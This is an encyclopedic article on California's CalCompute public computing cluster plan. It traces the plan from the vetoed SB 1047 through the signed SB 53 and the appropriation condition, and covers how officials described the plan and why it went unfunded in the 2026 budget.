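# Governor Newsom's signing of SB 53 and the CalCompute public computing plan

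## The first CalCompute proposal and the 2024 veto

CalCompute is a planned public cloud computing cluster for artificial intelligence (AI) research and development in California. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, included the plan in two bills that reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* creates a consortium to design the cluster, but only once the state has set aside money for the work.

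### Compute and the case for a public supply

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that data centres connect by the thousand. Anyone with money can rent time on them over the internet, but few companies rent them out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about two-thirds of the world cloud market, according to California Compute, a site that campaigns for CalCompute.

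Even the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs, while the big technology companies have hundreds of thousands, Russell Wald, who directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, said in Marketplace's October 2025 radio report *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*. A year earlier, a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis had given California legislators a starker comparison. The analysis, reproduced in full on CalMatters' bill-tracking page *SB 1047* (2024), quoted a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 GPUs while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. Wald's comparison is fairer, because the Post's figures compare a whole company with a single research group, but it still implies a gap of about a thousandfold. The Post also reported that industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in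 2022 and academia three.

Stella Biderman, executive director of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Marketplace that one reason people outside universities should care about public computing is that companies may prefer not to publish research that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits. Commercial frontier models are also closed to some degree, so outsiders cannot run certain experiments on them. When EleutherAI wanted to study how to stop a model from giving out bioweapon instructions, it had to build its own models from scratch. It relies on grants and donated cloud services. Startups complain about the price of computing. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group, helped write the case for CalCompute. Its director, Teri Olle, argued in the group's release *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024) that people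 with promising ideas in science or medicine cannot get the tools to pursue them.

A public cluster of a few thousand chips could let a lab train mid-sized models and examine their internals without asking a company's permission, but it would not give a university as much computing power as Meta. The federal government's pilot program for sharing AI resources with researchers amounts to roughly 5,000 high-end GPUs, about a seventieth of what Meta alone planned to buy. California Compute describes the pilot's capacity as too little for national needs.

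Even that much is expensive. New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities and the closest American counterpart to CalCompute, is a $400 million initiative. Supporters tend to answer the cost objection with precedents. Wald pointed out that public money had paid for the university research behind the internet, MRI scanners and the Global Positioning System. These examples show the value of public research but are little help in deciding whether one state should buy the machines. Private donations could reduce the cost to the state. However, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk and supported SB 1047, warned in comments to the Senate committee, reproduced by CalMatters, that the money would probably come from the same companies that the bill set out to regulate.

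A public owner would also have to keep replacing its chips, because they become outdated quickly. Marketplace reported that most federal supercomputers are already poorly suited to cutting-edge AI. Hanna Hajishirzi, a University of Washington computer scientist who works with the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, still wants new public infrastructure, and thinks government will probably have to subsidise commercial providers too.

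Her mention of subsidies is awkward for CalCompute, because the state may not need to own machines if it can pay for researchers to use a cloud company's. Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, replied in a CalMatters guest commentary, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, that a public cluster would complement private providers and be free of pressure to put commercial interests first. Biderman's point about independence is the better argument for ownership. A researcher whose findings might embarrass a cloud company has good reason to want a machine that the company does not control. Subsidised rental would probably give that researcher chips sooner, but the researcher would still depend on the company.

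### How California funds a new programme

California's fiscal year begins on 1 July. The governor sends the Legislature a proposed budget in January and revises it in May using newer revenue figures (the "May Revision"). By 15 June the Legislature must pass a budget bill, which becomes the budget act when the governor signs it. The two sides are often still bargaining then, so they amend the act with follow-up bills. In June 2023, the California Assembly Budget Committee (2023) described one such bill, meant to carry out that year's budget agreement, and noted that legislative staff sometimes call this kind of bill a "Budget Bill Junior".

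Most other bills contain no money. A legislator can write a new programme into law with a clause that it takes effect only if the Legislature makes an appropriation, which is a legal grant of state money for a stated purpose. The clause makes the bill easier to pass because voting for it doesn't commit the state to any spending. It also means the programme can remain in law for years without anyone being required to act on it.

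### CalCompute inside SB 1047

The name CalCompute predates SB 1047. In September 2023 Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which outlines a legislator's plans and invites comment before the full text is written. His office's release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described CalCompute as a cluster for AI researchers and smaller developers, housed in the state's public university system, and credited a Stanford proposal for a National Research Cloud. Wiener therefore paired the cluster with safety rules for large developers from the start.

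Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three co-sponsors, which in Sacramento means outside groups that backed the bill and worked to pass it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Olle's group, Economic Security California Action, treated the computing cluster as the main feature, and its release on the bill led with the "public cloud" before discussing the safety testing.

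The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed a good deal between spring and summer. The table compares the April amendment with the final version, which both houses passed in August. GovOps is the state's Government Operations Agency, and UC is the University of California.

| | April 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Consultants working for the Department of Technology | A 14-member consortium in GovOps |
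| The task | Create the cluster | Develop a framework for creating it |
| Host | None named | UC, "to the extent possible" |
| Reports to the Legislature | One every year | One, by 1 January 2026 |
| Private money | The department may take donations and grants | UC may take donations if it hosts the cluster |
| Takes effect | Only on an appropriation in a budget act | Only on an appropriation in a budget act |

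The second row shows the most important change. In April the bill required a state department to have a cluster created, but by August it instead required a committee to write a plan for one. The final section did not require anyone to build CalCompute after the plan was submitted.

Some of the other changes follow from criticism collected by legislative staff. The Senate Judiciary analysis urged Wiener to add transparency and accountability measures to keep industry from co-opting the project, and passed on the Future of Life Institute's concern about donors. By the Assembly hearing of 18 June, Wiener had promised to keep working on moving CalCompute into the university system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text partly addressed both issues. It took fundraising away from the Department of Technology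 and moved the cluster back towards the universities, where SB 294 had put it a year earlier.

The governor would have had the most influence over the consortium, because the secretary of GovOps, whom the governor appoints, would have picked eight of its 14 members. The leaders of the Senate and the Assembly would have picked three each. The members were to come from universities and national laboratories, labour organisations, ethicists and consumer advocates, technical experts and state agencies. Their design had to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and help its users, so vouchers for commercial clouds would not have been enough.

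Neither version of the CalCompute section included a dollar amount. The consortium was to estimate the cost of building and maintaining the cluster, suggest funding sources, and propose how to choose users and projects.

The 2024 budget act was already law when the bill passed, so unless legislators amended that act, the first chance to fund the consortium would have been the June 2025 budget. That would have left only about six months to appoint 14 people and produce the plan.

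Most of SB 1047 concerned developers of AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disaster. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could have sued them.

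Those duties drew nearly all the criticism. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told legislators that the bill made developers guard against imagined threats, but praised the inclusion of CalCompute in the same submission. The Senate analysis had quoted Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, on how far the public sector lagged behind industry in resources and talent, the problem CalCompute was meant to address. Yet California Compute lists her among the bill's notable opponents. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

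### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September with a letter to the Senate. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation that went into them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

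Newsom wrote that he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence. On the day of the veto, he also announced a working group to provide some of that evidence, with Li as one of its leaders.

Newsom's veto letter does not mention CalCompute. He summarised the bill as a set of duties for developers and for companies that supply them with computing power, plus a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models. He left out the CalCompute consortium, which the bill would have placed in the same agency as the board. A California governor can veto individual spending items in a budget but must accept or reject any other bill whole, so the veto also blocked CalCompute, although Newsom made no written objection to it.

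He gave no budget reason either, though he often cited the budget when vetoing other bills that season. *Governor's Vetoes* (Hummelt and Fuentes, 2024) collects his messages on other Senate bills. He vetoed SB 301, a rebate scheme for converting cars to zero-emission vehicles, citing a $44.9 billion shortfall and a lack of identified funding. He vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems, partly because of costs that the 2024 budget act did not cover. He vetoed even SB 571, which asked for a study and a report on wildfire evacuation routes, partly because it needed ongoing funding. He could have raised a similar objection to the CalCompute consortium, which would have had to write a report on a computing cluster.

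CalCompute could not cost anything until a budget act funded it, so Newsom had less reason to mention its cost than he would have had with a programme that started spending immediately. His silence is as consistent with never having given the cluster much thought as it is with approval.

The bill's backers noticed the loss of CalCompute. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists low-cost compute for researchers and startups among the things the bill would have provided. Olle's group, Economic Security California Action, put CalCompute in the subheading of its statement, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

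In a January 2025 commentary for CalMatters, Foster complained that coverage of SB 1047 had centred on safety while the cluster stayed "hidden in the bill", and she told lawmakers not to let it "die on the vine". She likened compute to a highway system and CalCompute to the Postal Service and public investment in broadband. She wanted CalCompute open to researchers, government agencies and entrepreneurs who could not afford current prices. Foster was not a neutral observer, since Olle's group is an affiliate of the Economic Security Project's political arm. But legislators could accept her whole argument without taking a view on how to regulate frontier models, which gave it a practical advantage over the bill Newsom had vetoed.

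## What SB 53 requires for CalCompute

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an early copy of the bill from an online archive of AI legislation, has only two parts. The first covers CalCompute, and the second bars companies that have spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model from punishing employees who report serious dangers. The bill dropped the safety protocols, audits and shutdown duties that had caused trouble in 2024.

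For several months, CalCompute was half of a short bill. Legislative staff listed the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", and the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) received no timely opposition before its April hearing. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to the bill history in Plural's *SB 53* (2025). That vote is weak evidence that senators wanted to pay for a cluster, because the CalCompute section already depended on a later appropriation.

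### The summer amendments

Newsom's expert group published its final report on 17 June, and in July Wiener rewrote the bill based on it. The 17 July version required large developers to publish safety protocols, issue a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and, from 2030, hire independent auditors. It set penalties of up to $10 million.

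Legislators cut much of this back on 5 September. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 changes, none of which concerns CalCompute. The changes include dropping the audits, lowering the maximum penalty to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Hardly anyone was arguing about CalCompute. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, but their long letter, which Assembly staff quoted, is about thresholds, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and fines. Anthropic, the AI developer, wrote in support and also discussed only the rules for companies. The University of California, the intended host, was listed as a supporter. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 the next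 day. By then, the bill's subject had become "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

### Did the expert report recommend CalCompute?

The UC CalCompute Coalition, the group behind the California Compute site, says in its list of official sources that the June report's recommendations informed SB 53's final provisions, "including the CalCompute Consortium structure".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does not mention CalCompute or a consortium, and it takes no position on any bill. Its recommendations cover transparency, outside evaluation of models, whistleblowers, incident reporting and the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers. It discusses compute mostly as a possible threshold, based on the number of operations used to train a model. Researchers' access to compute comes up only near the end, in a summary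 of more than 60 responses to the March 2025 draft. Several respondents stressed the importance of public research money, pointing to New York's Empire AI and to "the deficits in access to compute for researchers". The report lists this among topics outside its scope and makes no recommendation on it.

The plan for a 14-member consortium in GovOps also predates the experts' report. It was in the final version of SB 1047 in August 2024, before Newsom asked for a report, and in SB 53 by early March 2025, about two weeks before the experts released their draft. Legislators later changed how the seats were divided, but the report contains no advice on that.

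The mix-up may come from the bill's sponsors. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they and their allies matched the bill's provisions on safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection to quotations from the report. For CalCompute, they quoted nothing from the report and cited New York's cluster instead. But in closing they wrote that SB 53 implements the report's recommendations by combining transparency rules with a public cluster, which gives the impression that the experts had asked for both. The Legislature was more careful in its findings at the start of the Act, which praise the experts' principles but never mention public computing.

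When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for evidence-based policy, but the process he set up to supply that evidence never assessed CalCompute. This does not mean that the experts opposed it. Li, one of the three leaders, had complained publicly about how far the public sector lagged behind industry. The group read Newsom's request as being about the governance of frontier models, which did not include a computing cluster.

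### Section 11546.8, step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the plan in section 11546.8 of the Government Code. The section sets up a consortium within GovOps whose one job is to develop a framework for creating CalCompute. The cluster is supposed to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", at a minimum by fostering research that benefits the public and widening access to computing.

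The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that CalCompute is established within UC "to the extent possible", but the section does not require UC to accept it. The consortium will also dissolve before anything is built, so in practice it can only negotiate with UC and write a plan that suits the university.

As in SB 1047, CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to go with it. The section leaves open who the owner would be, how many chips the cluster would have and what users would pay. It doesn't mention startups, although Wiener's office promised that the cluster would serve them. The consortium would have to settle all of this in the framework report, which has seven required elements:

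- a survey of the cloud computing infrastructure that public bodies, companies and non-profits already have in California
- the cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of funding
- recommendations for governance and day-to-day operation
- recommendations on use, including a process for choosing users and projects
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce and of how CalCompute could help to strengthen it
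- a detailed description of any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with companies and other non-governmental bodies
- ways to give priority to the current public sector workforce in creating and running the cluster

The consortium must show that any partnership it proposes complies with the preference for UC and the requirements for the platform and staff. It could propose buying chips or services from a technology company, but a plan to rent the whole cluster from Amazon would not comply.

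The secretary of GovOps appoints eight of the 14 members: four from UC, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations whose workers are affected. The Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from stakeholder groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The secretary, whom the governor appoints, picks a majority, as under SB 1047. Cloud companies and startups have no reserved seats, though the secretary could choose technical experts from among them.

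Consortium members are reimbursed for expenses but not paid, and the consortium dissolves when the Legislature receives its report. Legislators added both rules between the early March text and April. If CalCompute is established within UC, the university may accept private donations for it. The section doesn't limit who may give, so it doesn't address the Future of Life Institute's concern about money from AI companies.

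| | SB 1047, final version (2024) | SB 53, as signed (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Develop a framework | Develop a framework |
| Host | UC, "to the extent possible" | UC, "to the extent possible" |
| Platform | Fully owned and hosted, with staff | Fully owned and hosted, with staff |
| Members | 14, from five groups including state agencies | 14, from four groups with a fixed number of seats each; none for state agencies |
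| Who appoints | GovOps secretary eight; leaders of the Senate and Assembly three each | GovOps secretary eight; Assembly Speaker three; Senate Rules Committee three |
| Report due | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Private donations | UC may take them if it is the host | UC may take them if it is the host |
| Takes effect | On an appropriation in a budget act | On an appropriation in a budget act "or other measure" |

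Wiener brought the plan back almost intact. He changed only the division of seats, the wording of the condition in the last row, and the deadline, which moved by exactly a year.

### The appropriation condition

Subdivision (k), the last in the section, makes all of this operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure", for the section's purposes. Public.Law's *Section 69999.28* reproduces an article of the state's Education Code that has nearly the same condition. SB 53 itself supplied no money, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses marked it "Appropriation: No".

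The added words "or other measure" make the funding condition easier to meet. SB 1047 required the money to come in a budget act, but under SB 53 legislators can put it in any bill, at any point in the session. The section sets no minimum, so on its face a small sum would be enough, but the money must be for this section. A general increase in GovOps's budget or a grant to UC for computers would not obviously count. A private gift could not replace the appropriation, because only the Legislature can appropriate money.

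SB 53 establishes the CalCompute consortium only once money is appropriated. Subdivision (k) suspends the whole section until then, including its opening words, "There is hereby established", so Newsom's signature did not create the consortium. The California Legislature's staff wrote in the floor analysis that the bill establishes the consortium "upon appropriation". Without that money, the secretary, the Speaker and the Rules Committee have no duty to appoint anyone, and there is no body for appointees to join. The UC CalCompute Coalition reads the law the same way and has been nominating candidates while it campaigns for the money.

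GovOps must submit the framework report by 1 January 2027 only if the section is operative by then, which requires an appropriation. Without one, GovOps will not have missed a legal deadline and will not owe the Legislature an explanation.

Late funding would complicate the schedule because legislators set a fixed calendar date for the report instead of allowing, say, 18 months from the appropriation. Funding in the June 2026 budget would leave about six months to fill 14 seats and design a computing cluster, as SB 1047 would have done a year earlier. If funding came in 2027, the section would take effect after the deadline had passed, and the Legislature could set a new date or accept a late report. The consortium would continue in the meantime, because it dissolves only when the report is submitted and the section has no expiry date.

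CalCompute is the only part of SB 53 that depends on the Legislature appropriating money. The Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General and the Department of Technology must produce annual reports starting around 1 January 2027 with or without an appropriation, and the developers' duties also apply either way.

### What the design would cost, and what comes after it

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported in August that GovOps estimated the total cost of planning CalCompute at $2.5 million. The money would pay for expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff to manage the project, do the research and write the report. GovOps could not break the figure down, and expected to rely on contract workers because the bill allowed so little time. Committee staff gave a looser estimate, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions.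 Members' expenses would add at most tens of thousands of dollars.

The GovOps estimate is hard to check because it has no breakdown, but even if it is off by a factor of two, it is tiny next to the cost of a cluster. Empire AI's $400 million is 160 times the GovOps figure. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Appropriations did not estimate the cost of building CalCompute. They wrote only that UC might face operating costs of an "unknown but potentially significant amount", which donations could partly offset. Estimating the construction cost is one of the consortium's tasks, so the Legislature approved the plan without knowing what CalCompute would cost.

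The section gives the consortium no power to buy chips or sign leases, and the $2.5 million would pay for a document. Supporters and staff often described the two stages as one. The sponsors wrote that SB 53 would "set in motion" CalCompute, and one passage of the Assembly floor analysis describes a consortium "to create a public computing cluster".

The Legislature could ignore that document, as it could have under SB 1047. Section 11546.8 does not require a vote or even a hearing on the framework, and once the consortium dissolved, no official body would be left to press for one. To get a working cluster, legislators would have to decide to build it, make a second and far larger appropriation, and keep paying for staff, electricity and replacement chips. UC or another host would also have to agree to run it.

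## How Newsom presented CalCompute at the signing

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. His office published a press release and a signing message, which is his formal letter to the Legislature explaining why he signed the bill. The press release describes CalCompute in two sentences, and the signing message does not mention it.

### The press release

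Newsom had raised his main theme five days earlier at an event in New York with former President Bill Clinton. He said a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025), though neither he nor his office would say which bill he meant. He added that the state had worked with industry but "didn't submit to industry".

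Newsom had reasons to stress balance. OpenAI had warned him in a letter that SB 53 would duplicate federal and international rules, as GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that startups could not cope with 50 different sets of state rules.

The press release is headlined *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025). In it, Newsom said that California could protect communities while letting the AI industry thrive, and that "This legislation strikes that balance." He did not mention the CalCompute cluster in his quotation, and neither did Wiener or the three leaders of the expert group in theirs. The three leaders praised the law's move towards transparency.

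CalCompute appears only near the end of Newsom's signing announcement, in a list of five things the law does. It is the only item under "Innovation". Under "Transparency", large developers must publish their safety frameworks. "Safety" covers incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and "Accountability" covers whistleblower protection and fines. Under "Responsiveness", the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year.

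CalCompute mattered more to the argument than the two sentences about it suggest. Every other item in the list was a rule for AI companies or a task for a regulator, so without CalCompute, Newsom's office would have had nothing there to balance them. The office introduced the list as "new requirements for frontier AI developers", which doesn't describe CalCompute.

The rest of the release supports the innovation theme with figures about private business. California has 32 of the top 50 AI companies, and Bay Area firms attracted more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2024. Newsom's office did not mention the shortage of compute at universities.

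### How accurate was it?

The governor's office wrote that the consortium would "develop a framework for creating a public computing cluster". From this wording, a careful reader could correctly understand the most important point, that the state was going to plan a cluster but had not yet decided to build one.

The press release's next sentence misapplies the name, referring to "The consortium, called CalCompute". The statute gives the name to the cluster, "to be known as 'CalCompute'" in the text that CounselStack reproduces, and doesn't name the consortium. The mistake could mislead people later, because the consortium could meet for a year without owning any computing hardware. Anyone who learned the name from the press release might hear that CalCompute was up and running and assume that researchers were using it.

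Newsom's office also attributed one of the statute's aims for the cluster to the consortium, writing in the release that the consortium "will advance" safe and ethical AI by fostering research and innovation. The office left out the statute's other aim, wider access to computing, the one the plan's supporters had campaigned for.

The release's most serious omission is that the consortium had to wait for an appropriation. It says SB 53 "establishes" the consortium and presents it just like the other four items, which did not have to wait for one.

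Newsom's office did not mention funding, and neither does the state's official list of reports owed to the Legislature. That list, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, gives GovOps a due date of 1 January 2027.

### The signing message

California's constitution provides for veto messages but not signing messages, which are optional. According to Micheli (2025), in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, governors can use signing messages to direct a state agency or ask legislators for a follow-up bill. The messages are not binding, but agencies and the Legislature generally follow them. Micheli lists 24 from the 2025 session, including the one for SB 53.

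*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, published by the campaign site California Compute, contains a full transcription of Newsom (2025). The transcription matches a sentence that GovTech quoted from the message, and a site that campaigns for CalCompute would have had little reason to cut a reference to CalCompute.

In the message, Newsom told senators that SB 53 would "establish state-level oversight" of advanced AI and help the state respond to critical safety incidents. He described the experts' report as a roadmap for regulation. He devoted most of the second half to federal regulation, noting that the law already lets companies meet its incident-reporting rules through federal ones. He asked the Legislature to keep state law aligned with any national standards the federal government might adopt, without making it less strict than SB 53.

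Newsom also claims a balance here, but he bases it on regulating "prudently and proactively" and sparing businesses from conflicting rules. He could make his case for the bill without citing a public cluster, which suggests that CalCompute mattered more to the layout of the press release than to his decision to sign.

Newsom may have left CalCompute out of the message because senators already knew what was in the bill and the plan was uncontroversial. He had left it out of his veto letter too. Still, the message was an easy opportunity to advance the plan. The consortium's report was due in 15 months, nobody had funded it, and the governor was a few months away from proposing his next budget. He could have asked legislators to work with him on funding, but the only follow-up he requested concerned federal standards.

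Neither document promises money for CalCompute or gives a date for a working cluster. The press release also omits the framework report's due date.

### Who claimed more than Newsom

Senator Scott Wiener's office went much further in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release it issued while the bill was still on Newsom's desk. The office wrote that SB 53 "establishes a public cloud compute cluster" and called the bill "an industrial policy for AI" that was creating the cluster to provide infrastructure for startups and researchers. The release does not mention the consortium or the framework.

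The office used the same language on the day of the signing, in a release that Longterm Wiki preserves as *Governor Newsom Signs Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Law*. The release also linked CalCompute to two of Wiener's other causes, net neutrality and faster permits for advanced manufacturing plants. Wiener wrote the bill, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood it.

Newsom's office did not include CalCompute when it listed the parts of SB 53 that drew on the experts' report.

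The September release also quotes eight supporters of the bill, none of whom mentions CalCompute by name. Three are technology entrepreneurs, the kind of people Wiener's office said the cluster would serve. They praised the bill for the information it would produce about AI risks or for its approach to transparency. Mike Kubzansky, head of the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, came closest to mentioning CalCompute when he said the bill "democratizes AI".

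The sponsors made the cluster sound even closer to completion. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Olle celebrated "the creation of a public option for computing power through CalCompute" and said that it "arrives not a moment too soon". At the time, CalCompute existed only as an unfunded section of law.

Olle made an even stronger claim in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), a release from her group's affiliate, Economic Security Project. She said "we have an investment in the computing power," but California had not made one.

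The same release says CalCompute will "dilute" a market dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That seems unlikely even if the state builds it. A research cluster on the scale of New York's Empire AI could be very useful to universities without taking a noticeable share of those companies' business.

Some news organisations also reported that the law would create a computing cluster. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* said it "would also create CalCompute, a public cloud infrastructure". The trade publication StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill* was vaguer, describing an initiative to give startups and researchers access to "state-backed cloud computing services". Neither article explained that the first step was a report.

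Other outlets repeated the governor's mistake about the name. GovTech wrote that the bill creates "a research consortium, called CalCompute", and Datamation's *Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California’s First AI Safety Regulations* called it a "public computing consortium". So people who followed the news that week could have thought CalCompute was a cloud service or a committee, depending on what they read.

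A brief description of CalCompute could still be accurate. The news story *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reported that SB 53 "lays the groundwork for" a state-run cluster. The summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* says the law establishes a consortium "to develop a framework for the creation of CalCompute", which is accurate except that it omits the funding condition.

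Newsom's office claimed less for CalCompute than Wiener, the sponsors or KQED did. The governor had the most to lose from a bigger promise, since he would have been expected to fund it in his next budget. Wiener and the sponsors had spent two years asking for a cluster and wanted to announce one. Their wording may have hurt their cause, because people who believe the state has already created a public cluster have little reason to press legislators to fund it.

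California Compute, a campaign site run by the UC CalCompute Coalition, later gave Newsom a larger role than the record supports. Its profile *Gov. Gavin Newsom* says that his signature "formally established CalCompute" and that he described CalCompute as the law's "Innovation" pillar. That label comes from his office's list, and he did not use it in his own quotation or in the signing message. The claim that his signature established CalCompute also conflicts with the coalition's own reading of the law.

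### What Newsom said afterwards

Newsom did not mention CalCompute, which under the AI law would preferably be hosted by UC, in his annual address to the Legislature on 8 January 2026, the day before he submitted his budget. The address was the first of several good opportunities to do so over the following year. In the official transcript, *State of the State* (Newsom, 2026), he praised "the nation's first rules for responsible, ethical, and safe use of AI" and noted that New York had adopted California's approach. He also named AI among the fields that would define the state's next decade and boasted about UC's patents and its five new Nobel laureates.

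Newsom previewed several budget requests in the speech, including $1 billion for community schools and a five-year renewal of CalCompetes, a business tax credit. The word "CalCompute" does not appear in the transcript.

On 30 March, his office announced an executive order on how the state buys AI. The announcement, Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), includes a long list of what Newsom had done to advance AI in California. The list includes commissioning the experts' report and partnerships with Nvidia, Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft that were expanding AI training for over two million students and teachers. It omits CalCompute, which had been the only "Innovation" item six months earlier.

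A second order, on 21 May, dealt with AI and jobs. It directed state agencies to work with academics and companies on ways to make AI development more likely to serve the public good, which is close to CalCompute's purpose. The accompanying release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Governor of California, 2026), mentions the signing of SB 53 and says the law helps AI move forward "responsibly", but again leaves out the cluster.

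Newsom's administration returned to CalCompute in a November 2026 report on AI safety laws. In it, GovOps called for a publicly owned and operated CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). GovOps was now presenting the cluster as a way to check on AI companies, whereas Newsom's office had described it in the signing press release as the part of the law that would help innovation.

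Newsom's office promoted the GovOps report two days after its publication. The summary at the top of *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) highlights mandatory safety standards, independent oversight, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that can design its own successors. The summary leaves out the recommendation to establish CalCompute.

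## Funding and follow-through since the signing

California does not appear to have appropriated any money for CalCompute since Newsom signed SB 53. Instead, a private group called the "2026 CalCompute Consortium" was preparing its own report in December 2026. The group's director, Daniel Romo, said in StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May, and that the group then decided to form a consortium itself.

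### The 2026 budget

Newsom's January 2026 budget requested one position and $360,000 in one-time funds for the Department of Technology's duties under SB 53. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) lists the request for a vote without discussion on 23 April.

The same agenda lists three funding requests for GovOps, none of them for CalCompute. GovOps requested $4 million a year for the California Education Learning Lab, which gives grants to college faculty to improve their teaching. It also requested money for a council that coordinates education policy and about $3.6 million in the first year for a new Office of Civil Rights to deal with antisemitism and other discrimination in schools.

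Like CalCompute, the civil rights office came from laws passed in 2025. GovOps requested ten positions for it, at a first-year cost well above the $2.5 million the agency had estimated for planning CalCompute. So the administration was willing to request new money on this scale for GovOps that year.

By 28 May the list had grown to five items, but it still did not include CalCompute. The committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for that day added two items on Pell Grants, a form of federal student aid, and one on data sharing.

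Neither agenda covers UC, where legislators could also have put the money, and the Legislature kept changing the budget after May. On 26 June, senators amended the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 111* (2026) to add a GovOps item, 0511-002-0001, to the Budget Act of 2026 and to change two UC items. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026), which both houses passed on 1 September, changed that GovOps item and three UC items, and added another UC item.

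The titles and official summaries of both bills do not mention CalCompute, but they identify spending items only by number, so they can't rule out a grant for it. The new GovOps item could be for the Pell programme, for example, which had been added to the agency's requests that spring. Only the wording of the items would show whether either bill funds CalCompute.

Legislators probably did not give GovOps unpublicised money for the consortium over the summer. With that money, the agency would have had a legal duty to produce the framework report by 1 January, and little reason to let an outside group organise a substitute in the autumn. Romo, whose group had been campaigning for the money and working with GovOps, also said that CalCompute was omitted from the budget.

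The April agenda covered GovOps's requests from the January budget, and CalCompute was not among them. This suggests that the governor had not proposed the money in January and then withdrawn it, although Romo's reference to May could be read that way. The May Revision was probably just the last regular opportunity to add the money.

### The state's finances

Nobody in the administration, the Legislature or the sponsoring groups appears to have explained publicly why CalCompute received no funding, and the reason isn't clear from the state's finances.

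In January the administration projected a $2.9 billion shortfall for 2026–27, partly because federal policy changes had raised the cost of health coverage and food assistance. Solano Community College's *26-27 Adopted Budget* reports that tax revenue then grew faster than expected because investors were enthusiastic about AI, and that the enacted state budget showed no deficit for that year or the next. It also reports continuing concerns about longer-term deficits.

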